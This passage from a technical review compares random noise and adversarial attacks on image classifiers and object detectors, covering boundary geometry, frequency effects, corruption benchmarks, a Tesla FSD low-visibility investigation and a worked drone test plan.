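Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% it gives −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ from the clean image. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, or 388σ for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is.

The next table applies the formula to the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has a σ of 20.4 brightness levels. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change if the shortest change were spread evenly over all of them.

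| Errors in noise | Distance to the boundary | Length in brightness levels | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 26 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 47 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 63 | 0.16 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 97 | 0.25 |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to one in a million moves the boundary less than four times farther away. FGSM with an ε of one level makes a change of length 388, and if the model's weights are normally distributed, about 310 of that is toward the boundary. That would be enough to defeat all four classifiers in the table. Passing a Gaussian noise test is therefore very weak evidence of safety against FGSM.

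Adversarial robustness is much stronger evidence of robustness to random noise than the reverse. A model that truly resists small attacks in every direction should handle moderate Gaussian noise well, at least if its decision boundary is close to flat. For a flat boundary, if training doubles the distance to it from 2.33σ to 4.65σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the error rate in the same noise falls from 1% to less than two in a million.

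### Curved boundaries and other exceptions

Ford and colleagues tested how well the half-space describes real networks. They found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack. Most of the distances to the nearest error were close to the formula's predictions. An adversarially trained network differed most, with errors farther away than predicted.

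For single images, the formula can be far off. In one test, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's distance. How often noise produces one wrong label therefore doesn't show whether the boundary with another label is closer.

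A second result holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The errors are farthest away when they fill a half-space. The theorem applies to noisy copies and does not guarantee an error close to the clean image.

#### Robust to attacks but worse in noise

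A network can also resist attacks in a way that fails under random noise. Ford and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. With 20% pepper noise, which turns pixels black, it classified 27.5% of digits correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. Under strong Gaussian noise, it classified 78.2% correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

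The trained network seems to have learned to threshold each pixel. Digits are almost purely black and white, so a limited attack cannot push a pixel across the threshold, but larger random changes can. The network therefore resists changes up to the attack's limit without moving the decision boundary away in every direction, so the formula's assumption does not hold.

Noise tests take little compute and can still expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several published defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in noise, and earlier work had shown that they only hide the gradient from the attacker. A defence deserves suspicion if it is said to move errors farther away but leaves the error rate in noise unchanged, although a real gain against one attack can come with a loss in noise, as it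 did for the digit classifier.

### Applying the geometry to object detectors

All these measurements come from image classifiers, but the isoperimetric inequality applies to detectors without new experiments because it holds for any yes-or-no failure. For example, the error set can be all images in which the detector misses a particular pedestrian at a confidence threshold of 0.5. If the detector misses that pedestrian in 1% of noisy copies with σ = 20.4, at least half the copies are within a Euclidean distance of 47 levels of a miss. In a 640 by 640 pixel input, changing about 2,250 of the 1.2 million pixel values by one level each moves the image the same distance. However, reaching the nearest miss may require changing pixel values by fractions of a level, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

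An AP score cannot go into the half-space formula because it combines many objects and confidence thresholds and is not an error rate. A tester would have to count how often the detector misses each object over many noisy copies of the image. The tester would also need to check that the detector's boundaries are nearly flat, which none of these studies has measured. The detector's duplicate filter may make them less flat, since a small change in one box's score can decide whether another box is kept.

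The square-root rule suggests that object size matters too. If a detector used only the pixels inside the box, an object of 300 by 300 pixels would have 270,000 relevant values and a factor of about 520, while an object of 30 by 30 pixels would have 2,700 values and a factor of about 52. Random noise would then be much closer to an attack in efficiency when the object is small, which fits the larger losses on small objects in most noise tests. Detectors also use context outside the box, so the real difference between large and small objects is probably smaller.

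Attacking several objects at once need not require a larger ε. FGSM limits the change to each pixel separately, so if the detections of twenty pedestrians depend on different pixels, hiding all of them requires no larger change to any pixel than hiding one. If the limit applied to the total length of the perturbation instead, the attacker would have to divide the allowed change among the pedestrians.

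### How training on one kind of noise affects others

If noise errors and adversarial errors share a boundary, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gave classifiers some resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. It is hard to make errors in noise rare enough for the formula to predict much robustness. One network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

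In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared how both kinds of training affect accuracy under other corruptions. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the ImageNet-C tests for small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities. AutoAugment is a mixture of image changes chosen to improve accuracy on clean images, and they removed its brightness and contrast changes.

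| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Frosted glass | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
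| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Robustness carried over well between kinds of random noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise (the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise) by 29 points. Adversarial training, which used none of the random noise tests, raised it by 14 points. Both methods lowered accuracy in fog by about 18 points.

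The losses were larger at the highest severity. Ford and colleagues found that accuracy in the thickest fog was 76.6% for an ordinary network, 44.2% after adversarial training and 38.0% after training on mild Gaussian noise. The size of the loss also depends on the network used for comparison. The same adversarially trained network scored 77.0% on contrast changes in both papers, but the ordinary network scored 82.3% in one and 92.2% in the other.

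Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on which summary score is used. It raised average accuracy by nearly four points, but the mean corruption error, which divides each error rate by the ordinary network's, rose from 100 to 108. The ordinary network makes few errors under changed brightness, so an increase from 5% to 13% there counts heavily in that score. For a tester choosing a detector for a foggy road, the fog result is more useful than either average.

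#### JPEG compression can remove the benefit

Ford and colleagues also trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise. It averaged 67.5% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary network. On the published ImageNet-C files, which contain similar noise but also light JPEG compression, the noise-trained network scored 40.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%. The compression reduced the gain from 27 points to less than four, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

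Many cameras compress their pictures before a detector receives them. Developers who train on noise should add it before compression, as a real sensor does, and test the detector on compressed images. The classifier's loss suggests that a network can adapt to one exact texture of noise.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the gains and losses in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of regular wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail such as hair or grain. Most of the energy in natural photographs is in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

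Their explanation is that noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, which leaves it more exposed to fog. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training made a network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest.

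Placing a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network produced a similar trade-off. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise and from 56.8% to 87.7% behind frosted glass, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog. This is good evidence for the account, because the network had no training on noise or attacks.

#### Fog noise does not prepare a network for fog

The account fails in at least one case. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the average strength of simulated fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, as intended, but its accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%.

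Developers cannot choose training noise from a frequency chart alone. One suggested reason is that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which carry most of the picture. Another likely reason is that matching the strength of each frequency does not reproduce how the frequencies combine. Fog also reduces the contrast of the object itself, while added noise leaves the object's own signal intact.

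#### Attacks are not confined to fine detail

Blurring and JPEG compression remove fine detail, but adversarial noise can also contain low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that PGD spread its changes over all frequencies when it attacked an ordinary network, but used mainly low frequencies against an adversarially trained one. Filtering out fine detail is therefore not a reliable defence, because an attacker can target whatever frequencies a defence leaves in place.

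Some harmful patterns can be found without using a classifier's gradients. Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to ImageNet photographs, with an average change of at most 18 brightness levels. The worst patterns lowered a classifier's accuracy below 30%. The same classifier averaged 44.9% over the five levels of Gaussian noise, even though the mildest level is slightly stronger than these waves. When the waves were about 50% stronger, the worst patterns lowered accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognise the picture. Electrical interference can add regular stripes to a camera image, and a test with independent pixel noise could badly underestimate their effect.

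The frequency experiments used only classifiers. Zhang and Wang, and separately Winter and colleagues, report their adversarially trained detectors' scores on clean and attacked images, but these scores cannot show whether the detectors also became worse in fog. The trade-off is plausible for detectors because many use the same backbones as classifiers, but a developer should measure it before deploying an adversarially trained detector outdoors.

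### Noise and attacks of equal strength on detectors

Comparing random and adversarial noise directly requires using the same detector and the same measure of strength for both. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) do this for Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*. They define strength as the root mean square change over all pixel values and test strengths from 0.25 to 16 brightness levels. For adversarial noise, they use four versions of TOG, an adaptation of PGD for detectors, and run each for ten steps. They run FGSM only on segmentation models, which label every pixel, so their detector results do not cover FGSM.

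On Pascal VOC photographs, all four attacks did substantial damage at strengths of 2 or less and reduced AP to nearly zero at 4 and above. Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise had no visible effect up to a strength of 2, but both lowered AP at 4 and above, with salt-and-pepper noise doing more harm. On driving scenes from BDD100K, noise caused only a slight loss even at the higher strengths.

The comparison slightly favours the random noise. The attacks cannot change any pixel value by more than the stated strength, so their root mean square change can be smaller than that of the noise. The comparison still supports the prediction that adversarial changes are far more efficient than random ones, and it agrees with Jayasundara and colleagues, who found that random noise hardly affected DETR and DINO. The tested strengths are too widely spaced to check whether adversarial changes are several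 hundred times more efficient.

The noise in this test is also very mild. Gaussian noise at a strength of 16 is weaker than ImageNet-C's first severity level. Salt-and-pepper noise at that strength alters about 1.6% of the pixels in a mid-grey image, compared with 3% at ImageNet-C's first level. Faster R-CNN's flat scores at low noise strengths are therefore not evidence that it would pass an ordinary corruption test.

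#### Flagging a disturbed image

Görnhardt and colleagues mainly aimed to flag disturbed images automatically. Their detector represents each class with a Hadamard code rather than the separate output an ordinary detector uses. Each code is a string of ones and zeros that differs from every other class's code in exactly half its places. With four classes, the codes could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001.

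The network predicts each digit separately, so the digits can contradict each other. If it outputs 1000, the second digit rules out the first and third classes, the third digit rules out the first and second, and the fourth rules out the first and fourth, which leaves no class. The system measures how far the output is from the closest valid set of class probabilities. A small second network, trained only on clean images, estimates how much contradiction is normal at a given confidence, and the system flags images that depart from this pattern.

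The table gives the percentage chance that a disturbed image gets a higher warning score than a clean one, over all seven strengths. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the image | VOC | COCO | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the total loss | 93.9 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Attack that adds false objects | 94.7 | 75.1 | 83.0 |
| Attack that changes labels | 93.8 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| Attack that hides objects | 70.6 | 70.5 | 57.1 |
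| Gaussian noise | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 51.2 | 49.1 | 50.7 |

The system flagged most attacks better than chance but could not distinguish noisy images from clean ones, partly because the weaker noise did no harm and so left little to detect. But on VOC, the system scored only 51.1% for Gaussian noise at a strength of 16, where AP had already fallen. A likely explanation is that noise makes the detector miss objects without producing contradictory codes. Görnhardt and colleagues give a similar reason for the weaker results on hidden objects, which the detector confidently treats as background.

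With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean VOC images, the system flagged 83.9% of images with added false objects but only 1.7% of those with hidden objects. This weakness matters because an operator cannot see when the detector has missed an object.

Noise is easier to flag in some other tasks. For a segmentation model on Cityscapes, a version of the system scored 91.4% on Gaussian noise at a strength of 16. A segmentation model gives an output for every pixel, which provides much more evidence than a few boxes. The results against attacks are probably optimistic, because the attacks in these tests were not designed to keep the codes consistent. An attacker who knows about the system could add the warning score to the loss and try to lower it.

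### Rankings of detectors under noise and attack

If noise tests predict resistance to attacks, the same detectors should do well in both. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) ranked models on overhead images in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*. They tested detectors on DOTA images with Gaussian, salt-and-pepper, Poisson and random noise, and with fog, rain and snow. They attacked detectors with adversarial patches placed on or near objects, and used FGSM only against classifiers.

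| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Gaussian noise | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | VFNet |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Fog | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | Swin Transformer | YOLOv5 | Cascade R-CNN |
| APPA patch on the object | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 |
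| APPA patch beside the object | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN |
| CBA patch | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |

YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 took the top two places in all seven noise and weather tests, but neither was in the top five against the APPA patch beside the object or the CBA patch. Noise scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a detector that resists those patches. The YOLO models also led on clean images, so they may have done well in noise because they were more accurate to begin with. Patches also differ from FGSM because they change a small area a lot, while FGSM changes every pixel a little.

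Mei and colleagues tested classifiers against FGSM at three strengths on AID, a collection of aerial scenes. ViT-B/16, a transformer, ranked first under both Gaussian noise and the weakest FGSM attack, but dropped out of the top five at the two higher strengths and under ten-step PGD. ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, led in those three tests and came fourth under Gaussian noise. The rankings under random and adversarial noise overlap somewhat, but the top classifier also changed with the strength of FGSM. Under the strongest attack in the set, listed as AA, every classifier's accuracy was below 0.05%.

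## How well simulated tests predict performance in the field

A simulated test can predict how far a detector's score will fall in real use, or which of two detectors will do better. Predicting the ranking is easier, because a simulator that lowers every detector's score too much can still rank them correctly.

### Early checks on driving scenes

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues checked their corruption benchmark in three ways. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K and tested it on images of real rain and snow. They trained another version on daytime images and tested it on nighttime ones. They also ran their Cityscapes detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to the same street scenes using measured distances. The table gives AP after training on ordinary photographs, on repainted ones, and on both.

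| Test images | Ordinary | Repainted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.02 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Cityscapes-C | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |

Rain barely lowered the ordinary detector's score, but many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. Snow lowered it by 15% and night by 28%. The thickest fog, with a visibility of about 150 metres, nearly halved it. That fog was simulated because BDD100K's validation set had only 13 real foggy images.

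Michaelis and colleagues conclude that scores on simulated corruptions predict performance under natural ones. However, training on both kinds of image added five points on Cityscapes-C but at most one point in real rain, snow or darkness.

Simulated tests can favor a detector that does worse in the field. The detector trained only on repainted images beat the ordinary detector on Cityscapes-C and in simulated fog, but scored about five to seven points lower in BDD100K's real rain, snow and darkness. This is probably because the simulated damage is so severe that resistance to it outweighs a poor score on clean images, while BDD100K's weather is mild enough that the detector with the better clean score does better.

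### Synthetic and natural robustness in classifiers

The largest study of the question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it was created by altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified.

A more accurate classifier usually does better on any test set, so they first removed that advantage. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it lost 14 points instead of 5. Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy a model has beyond what its standard score predicts:

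ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Here β is a trend line fitted to models without any special robustness training. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

Models' effective robustness on synthetic images had little correlation with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

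This is strong evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a general robustness score, but much weaker evidence about weather, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs and none of the seven natural shifts in the study isolates fog, rain or darkness. A simulated fog score could fail to predict results on ImageNetV2 and still predict results in real fog. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a specific synthetic change may predict a specific natural one, though they found no single synthetic measure that consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts.

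Adversarial training carried over to one natural test, in which a classifier had to give consistent answers on similar video frames. Adversarially trained models had 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of videos, but their standard accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 points below ordinary ones on the difficult frames. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it was unreliable, and one model trained on 300 times as many images gained nothing.

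### COCO-O and real weather

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested detectors on natural variation. They searched the internet for unusual forms of COCO's 80 classes and labelled 6,782 images in six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored 37.4 AP on COCO but 16.4 on these images.

Only 961 of the COCO-O images show bad weather, so a detector's average score on COCO-O mostly reflects how well it recognises artwork, which matters little to a carmaker. Mao and colleagues report that the transformer detectors DETR and Deformable DETR had the worst effective robustness of the designs they compared. On the weather images, however, DETR kept 71% of its COCO score, while Faster R-CNN scored 25.1, which is 67% of its COCO score. DETR's poor average came from the other groups of images.

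Several detectors in the weather group also appear in the 2019 benchmark, which allows a direct check of simulated corruptions. The first two columns of scores below come from Michaelis and colleagues and the last from Mao and colleagues.

| Detector | Clean COCO | COCO-C | Real weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
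| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 25.9 |

Among five related detectors, COCO-C scores predicted the ranking in real weather better than clean scores did. Cascade R-CNN ranked first on clean images but third on both COCO-C and in real weather. The COCO-C and real-weather rankings differed only in the order of the last two detectors, whose scores were less than a point apart on both tests. Five related detectors are a small sample, and the two teams' copies may differ slightly.

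Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs, which raised scores on COCO-C, also raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4. But COCO-O contains paintings, and the repainted photographs were made to look like paintings, so this gain isn't independent support for the simulated test. An adversarially trained SSD scored lower on COCO-O than the ordinary version, 13.7 against 18.7.

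#### Current detectors

Recent detectors with similar scores on COCO differ greatly on COCO-O. The middle four rows of this table come from *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compares 15 fast open-vocabulary detectors. The last row comes from *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests a detector built on DINOv3, a seven-billion-parameter backbone. That detector's COCO score is calculated from its published effective robustness.

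| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% |
| YOLOEv11-L | 45.1 | 18.8 | 42% |
| YOLO-Worldv2.1-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | 59% |
| OV-DEIM-L | 45.9 | 43.3 | 94% |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | 98% |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.3 | 101% |

The best current detectors have nearly closed the gap that COCO-O was built to measure. Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that large models might do well because their training data already included such pictures. DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, and COCO-O's pictures came from public web searches, so some overlap is possible. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping images from their detector's training data, but this filtering did not cover the data used earlier to train its DINOv3 backbone.

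The DINOv3 detector does much worse on simulated damage. It scored 54.9 on COCO-C, about 11 points below its clean score, but its score did not drop on COCO-O. Faster R-CNN had scored similarly on the two tests, at 18.2 and 16.4. A plausible explanation is that a sketch of a dog keeps the outline, which a network can learn to use, while heavy noise or blur destroys information that training cannot restore. A detector with a high COCO-O score therefore still needs a corruption test. The DINOv3 detector also takes 2.7 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, so its scores are a poor guide to what a car or drone can achieve today.

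A new location can also change which detector is best. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors of two types of landmine on the ground. They ranked differently on images like the training set than on images with changes such as new terrain, light and viewpoint. Larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones from the same family. The study recommends testing in several unfamiliar places, since one new site cannot represent all the others.

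### Simulating the camera

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (nrtk) is designed to make simulated tests more realistic by modelling the camera. It differs from ImageNet-C mainly in using a sensor model called pyBSM. The software company Kitware built nrtk for the US defence department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that supplies tools for testing AI.

The user describes a camera and a viewing situation: focal length, aperture, pixel size, exposure, distance, and so on. The model works out how much each part blurs the picture. Engineers describe blur by a transfer function H, the share of contrast that survives at each level of detail, and multiply the parts together:

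H_total = H_optics × H_detector × H_motion × H_turbulence

The model then resamples the picture to the new camera's resolution and adds noise according to the light collected.

When a simulation varies a camera's physical settings, related effects change together. Halving the width of the aperture doubles the blur from diffraction (the spreading of light at the edge of the opening) and cuts the light to a quarter, which makes noise more visible. An ordinary corruption test changes blur and noise separately, so it may include combinations that no real camera would produce and omit some that one would.

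A parameter sweep changes one setting in steps, runs the detector at each step and plots the score. Suppose a drone's camera has pixels 5 micrometres wide and a focal length of 50 millimetres. The width of ground that one pixel covers is:

ground per pixel = pixel width × distance / focal length

| Distance | Ground per pixel | Length of a 4.5 m car |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 5 cm | 90 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 10 cm | 45 pixels |
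| 2,000 m | 20 cm | 22 pixels |
| 3,000 m | 30 cm | 15 pixels |

If recall drops below the required level between 1,000 and 2,000 metres, the operator knows roughly how close to fly. The sweep locates a limit, as Pettersen and Zhu's first-failure search does, but expresses it in metres. A sweep can only degrade images, so the source photographs must be sharper than any image the simulated camera would record. For example, a photograph with 10 centimetres per pixel is too coarse to show what the drone would see from 500 metres.

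Software tests can confirm that the code follows the equations for blur and noise that are standard in camera design, but a detector may still score differently on simulated and real pictures. The source photograph has its own blur, noise and compression, and the user may enter the wrong settings. To check whether the scores match, testers need to compare real and simulated pictures of similar objects under the same conditions.

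In their low-light study, Pais and colleagues made such a comparison with a different simulator and found a fairly close match. This supports using that simulator for that camera, but any other camera would need its own comparison.

### Overlays, rendered scenes and field trials

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image overlay | Very low, reuses labelled photographs | Exact strength, often with no physical unit | Leaves out most changes to the scene |
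| Sensor simulation | Low, but needs sharp photographs and camera data | Camera settings in physical units | Good for the camera; the scene stays as photographed |
| Rendered scene | High to build, then low per picture | Object, light, weather and viewpoint | Depends on artificial surfaces and materials |
| Field trial | High for every result | Little, since nobody can order fog | Complete, but only for that place and day |

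Sensor simulation cannot change the scene itself, such as by turning on a car's headlights, putting a tank behind a hill or wetting a road. Rendering can make all three changes, but the artificial look of the images may affect how detectors perform, as it probably did for YOLOv3 in the camouflage tests by Lou and colleagues. Field trials avoid both problems but produce the fewest results for the money. It makes sense to use cheap simulation to find the conditions most likely to cause failure, then spend the field budget on testing those conditions.

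### Crashes in reduced visibility

Deployed systems provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot, but it is hard to interpret. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. It opened the case in October 2024 after four crash reports. By March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

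In each crash added during NHTSA's investigation, Tesla's FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. It also either failed to detect that its view was degraded or did not warn the driver in time. An updated warning system would have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related. In July, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with replies due by August 12, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on October 13, 2026, lists no outcome.

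A failure rate cannbe calculated from these nine crashes because nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in glare or fog, how often the driver took over in time, or how many crashes went unreported. FSD also includes tracking, planning and a human supervisor, so a crash is not simply a detector error.

The crashes, which happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, are more useful for deciding what to test. ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions include fog but neither glare nor dust, so a good mPC would not have been evidence of good performance in those two conditions. AP also doesn't measure whether a system detects when visibility is too poor for it to work. A test for that would gradually increase the fog or glare and check whether the system issues a warning before it first misses a vehicle.

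### A worked test plan

Suppose a rescue service wants to buy a drone that finds people on open ground. The drone's detector must find at least 90% of them at one fixed confidence threshold.

#### Operating conditions

The service first writes down where and when it will fly. It chooses four levels of visibility (clear, 600, 300 and 150 metres), four levels of light from noon to dusk, three kinds of terrain and three heights. It specifies light in photons or electrons per pixel because cameras differ in how much light they collect at dusk. When conditions fall outside these limits, the drone should report that it cannot search reliably.

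#### Combined conditions

Standard corruption tests apply one change at a time, but fog at dusk, which combines two, is common. Fog and low light together can cause a failure that neither causes alone. Suppose a person is 10% brighter or darker than the background, and each background pixel collects 10,000 photons in daylight. The difference is then 1,000 photons per pixel, 10 times the shot noise of 100.

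| Condition | Difference | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Fog that leaves 37% of contrast | 370 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Dusk with 1% of the light | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 3.7 | 10 | 0.37 |

This assumes that the fog is about as bright as the background and ignores read noise. If the detector needs a ratio of at least 0.5, it passes the fog and dusk tests separately but fails when fog and dusk coincide.

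The four lists give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, and a simulator can run them all. If 144 runs are too many, 16 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings, though they can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings combine. The service then runs field tests on the three combinations with the lowest simulated recall.

#### Sample size

For each of the three, volunteers lie or sit at 200 different spots and the drone flies over each spot once. The service knows where the volunteers are, so it can count a miss even when fog hides someone completely, which isn't possible in a test labelled from photographs.

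The drone passes a condition if it misses no more than 12 of the 200 people. A drone with a true recall of 90% would pass about 3% of the time, so a pass gives at least 95% confidence that recall is above 90%. With fewer trials, the drone must exceed 90% by a wider margin to give the same confidence. It must find everyone in 29 trials, or miss at most one person in 46.

A drone that truly finds 95% of people passes the test in any one condition about 80% of the time, and in all three only about half the time. A drone that finds 97% will almost always pass. A manufacturer therefore needs to aim well above the pass mark or pay for more trials.

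These figures assume that the trials are independent. Successive video frames are not, because a person hidden in one frame is usually hidden in the next. If trials come in groups of m with correlation r between them, the effective number is:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

If frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.3, then 200 frames from ten flights, 20 from each, provide only about as much information as 30 independent trials. The same problem affects comparisons between detectors. Chen and colleagues handled a version of it when calculating confidence intervals by resampling whole types of corruption, keeping all five severities together. The rescue service could resample whole flights in the same way.

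#### The pass mark

Before the first flight, the service records the detector version, the confidence threshold, the limit of 12 misses and the permitted reasons for discarding a trial. It also sets a limit on false alarms, for example one per ten minutes of flight. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass by setting the threshold so low that the drone marks rocks as people.

The rules should be fixed in advance because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If 20 versions of a detector each truly find 90% of people and are tested separately, the chance that at least one passes is almost half. A detector that fails should therefore be retested at new locations after retraining, and the report should state how many attempts preceded the pass.

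The service should also record the simulator's prediction for each field condition in advance. If the drone finds 188 of 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 0.90 to 0.97. A simulated recall of 0.93 would be consistent with that result. A simulated recall of 0.75 would mean the simulator makes detection too hard in that condition, and the service should correct the simulator before relying on its scores for the 141 combinations the service never tested in flight.
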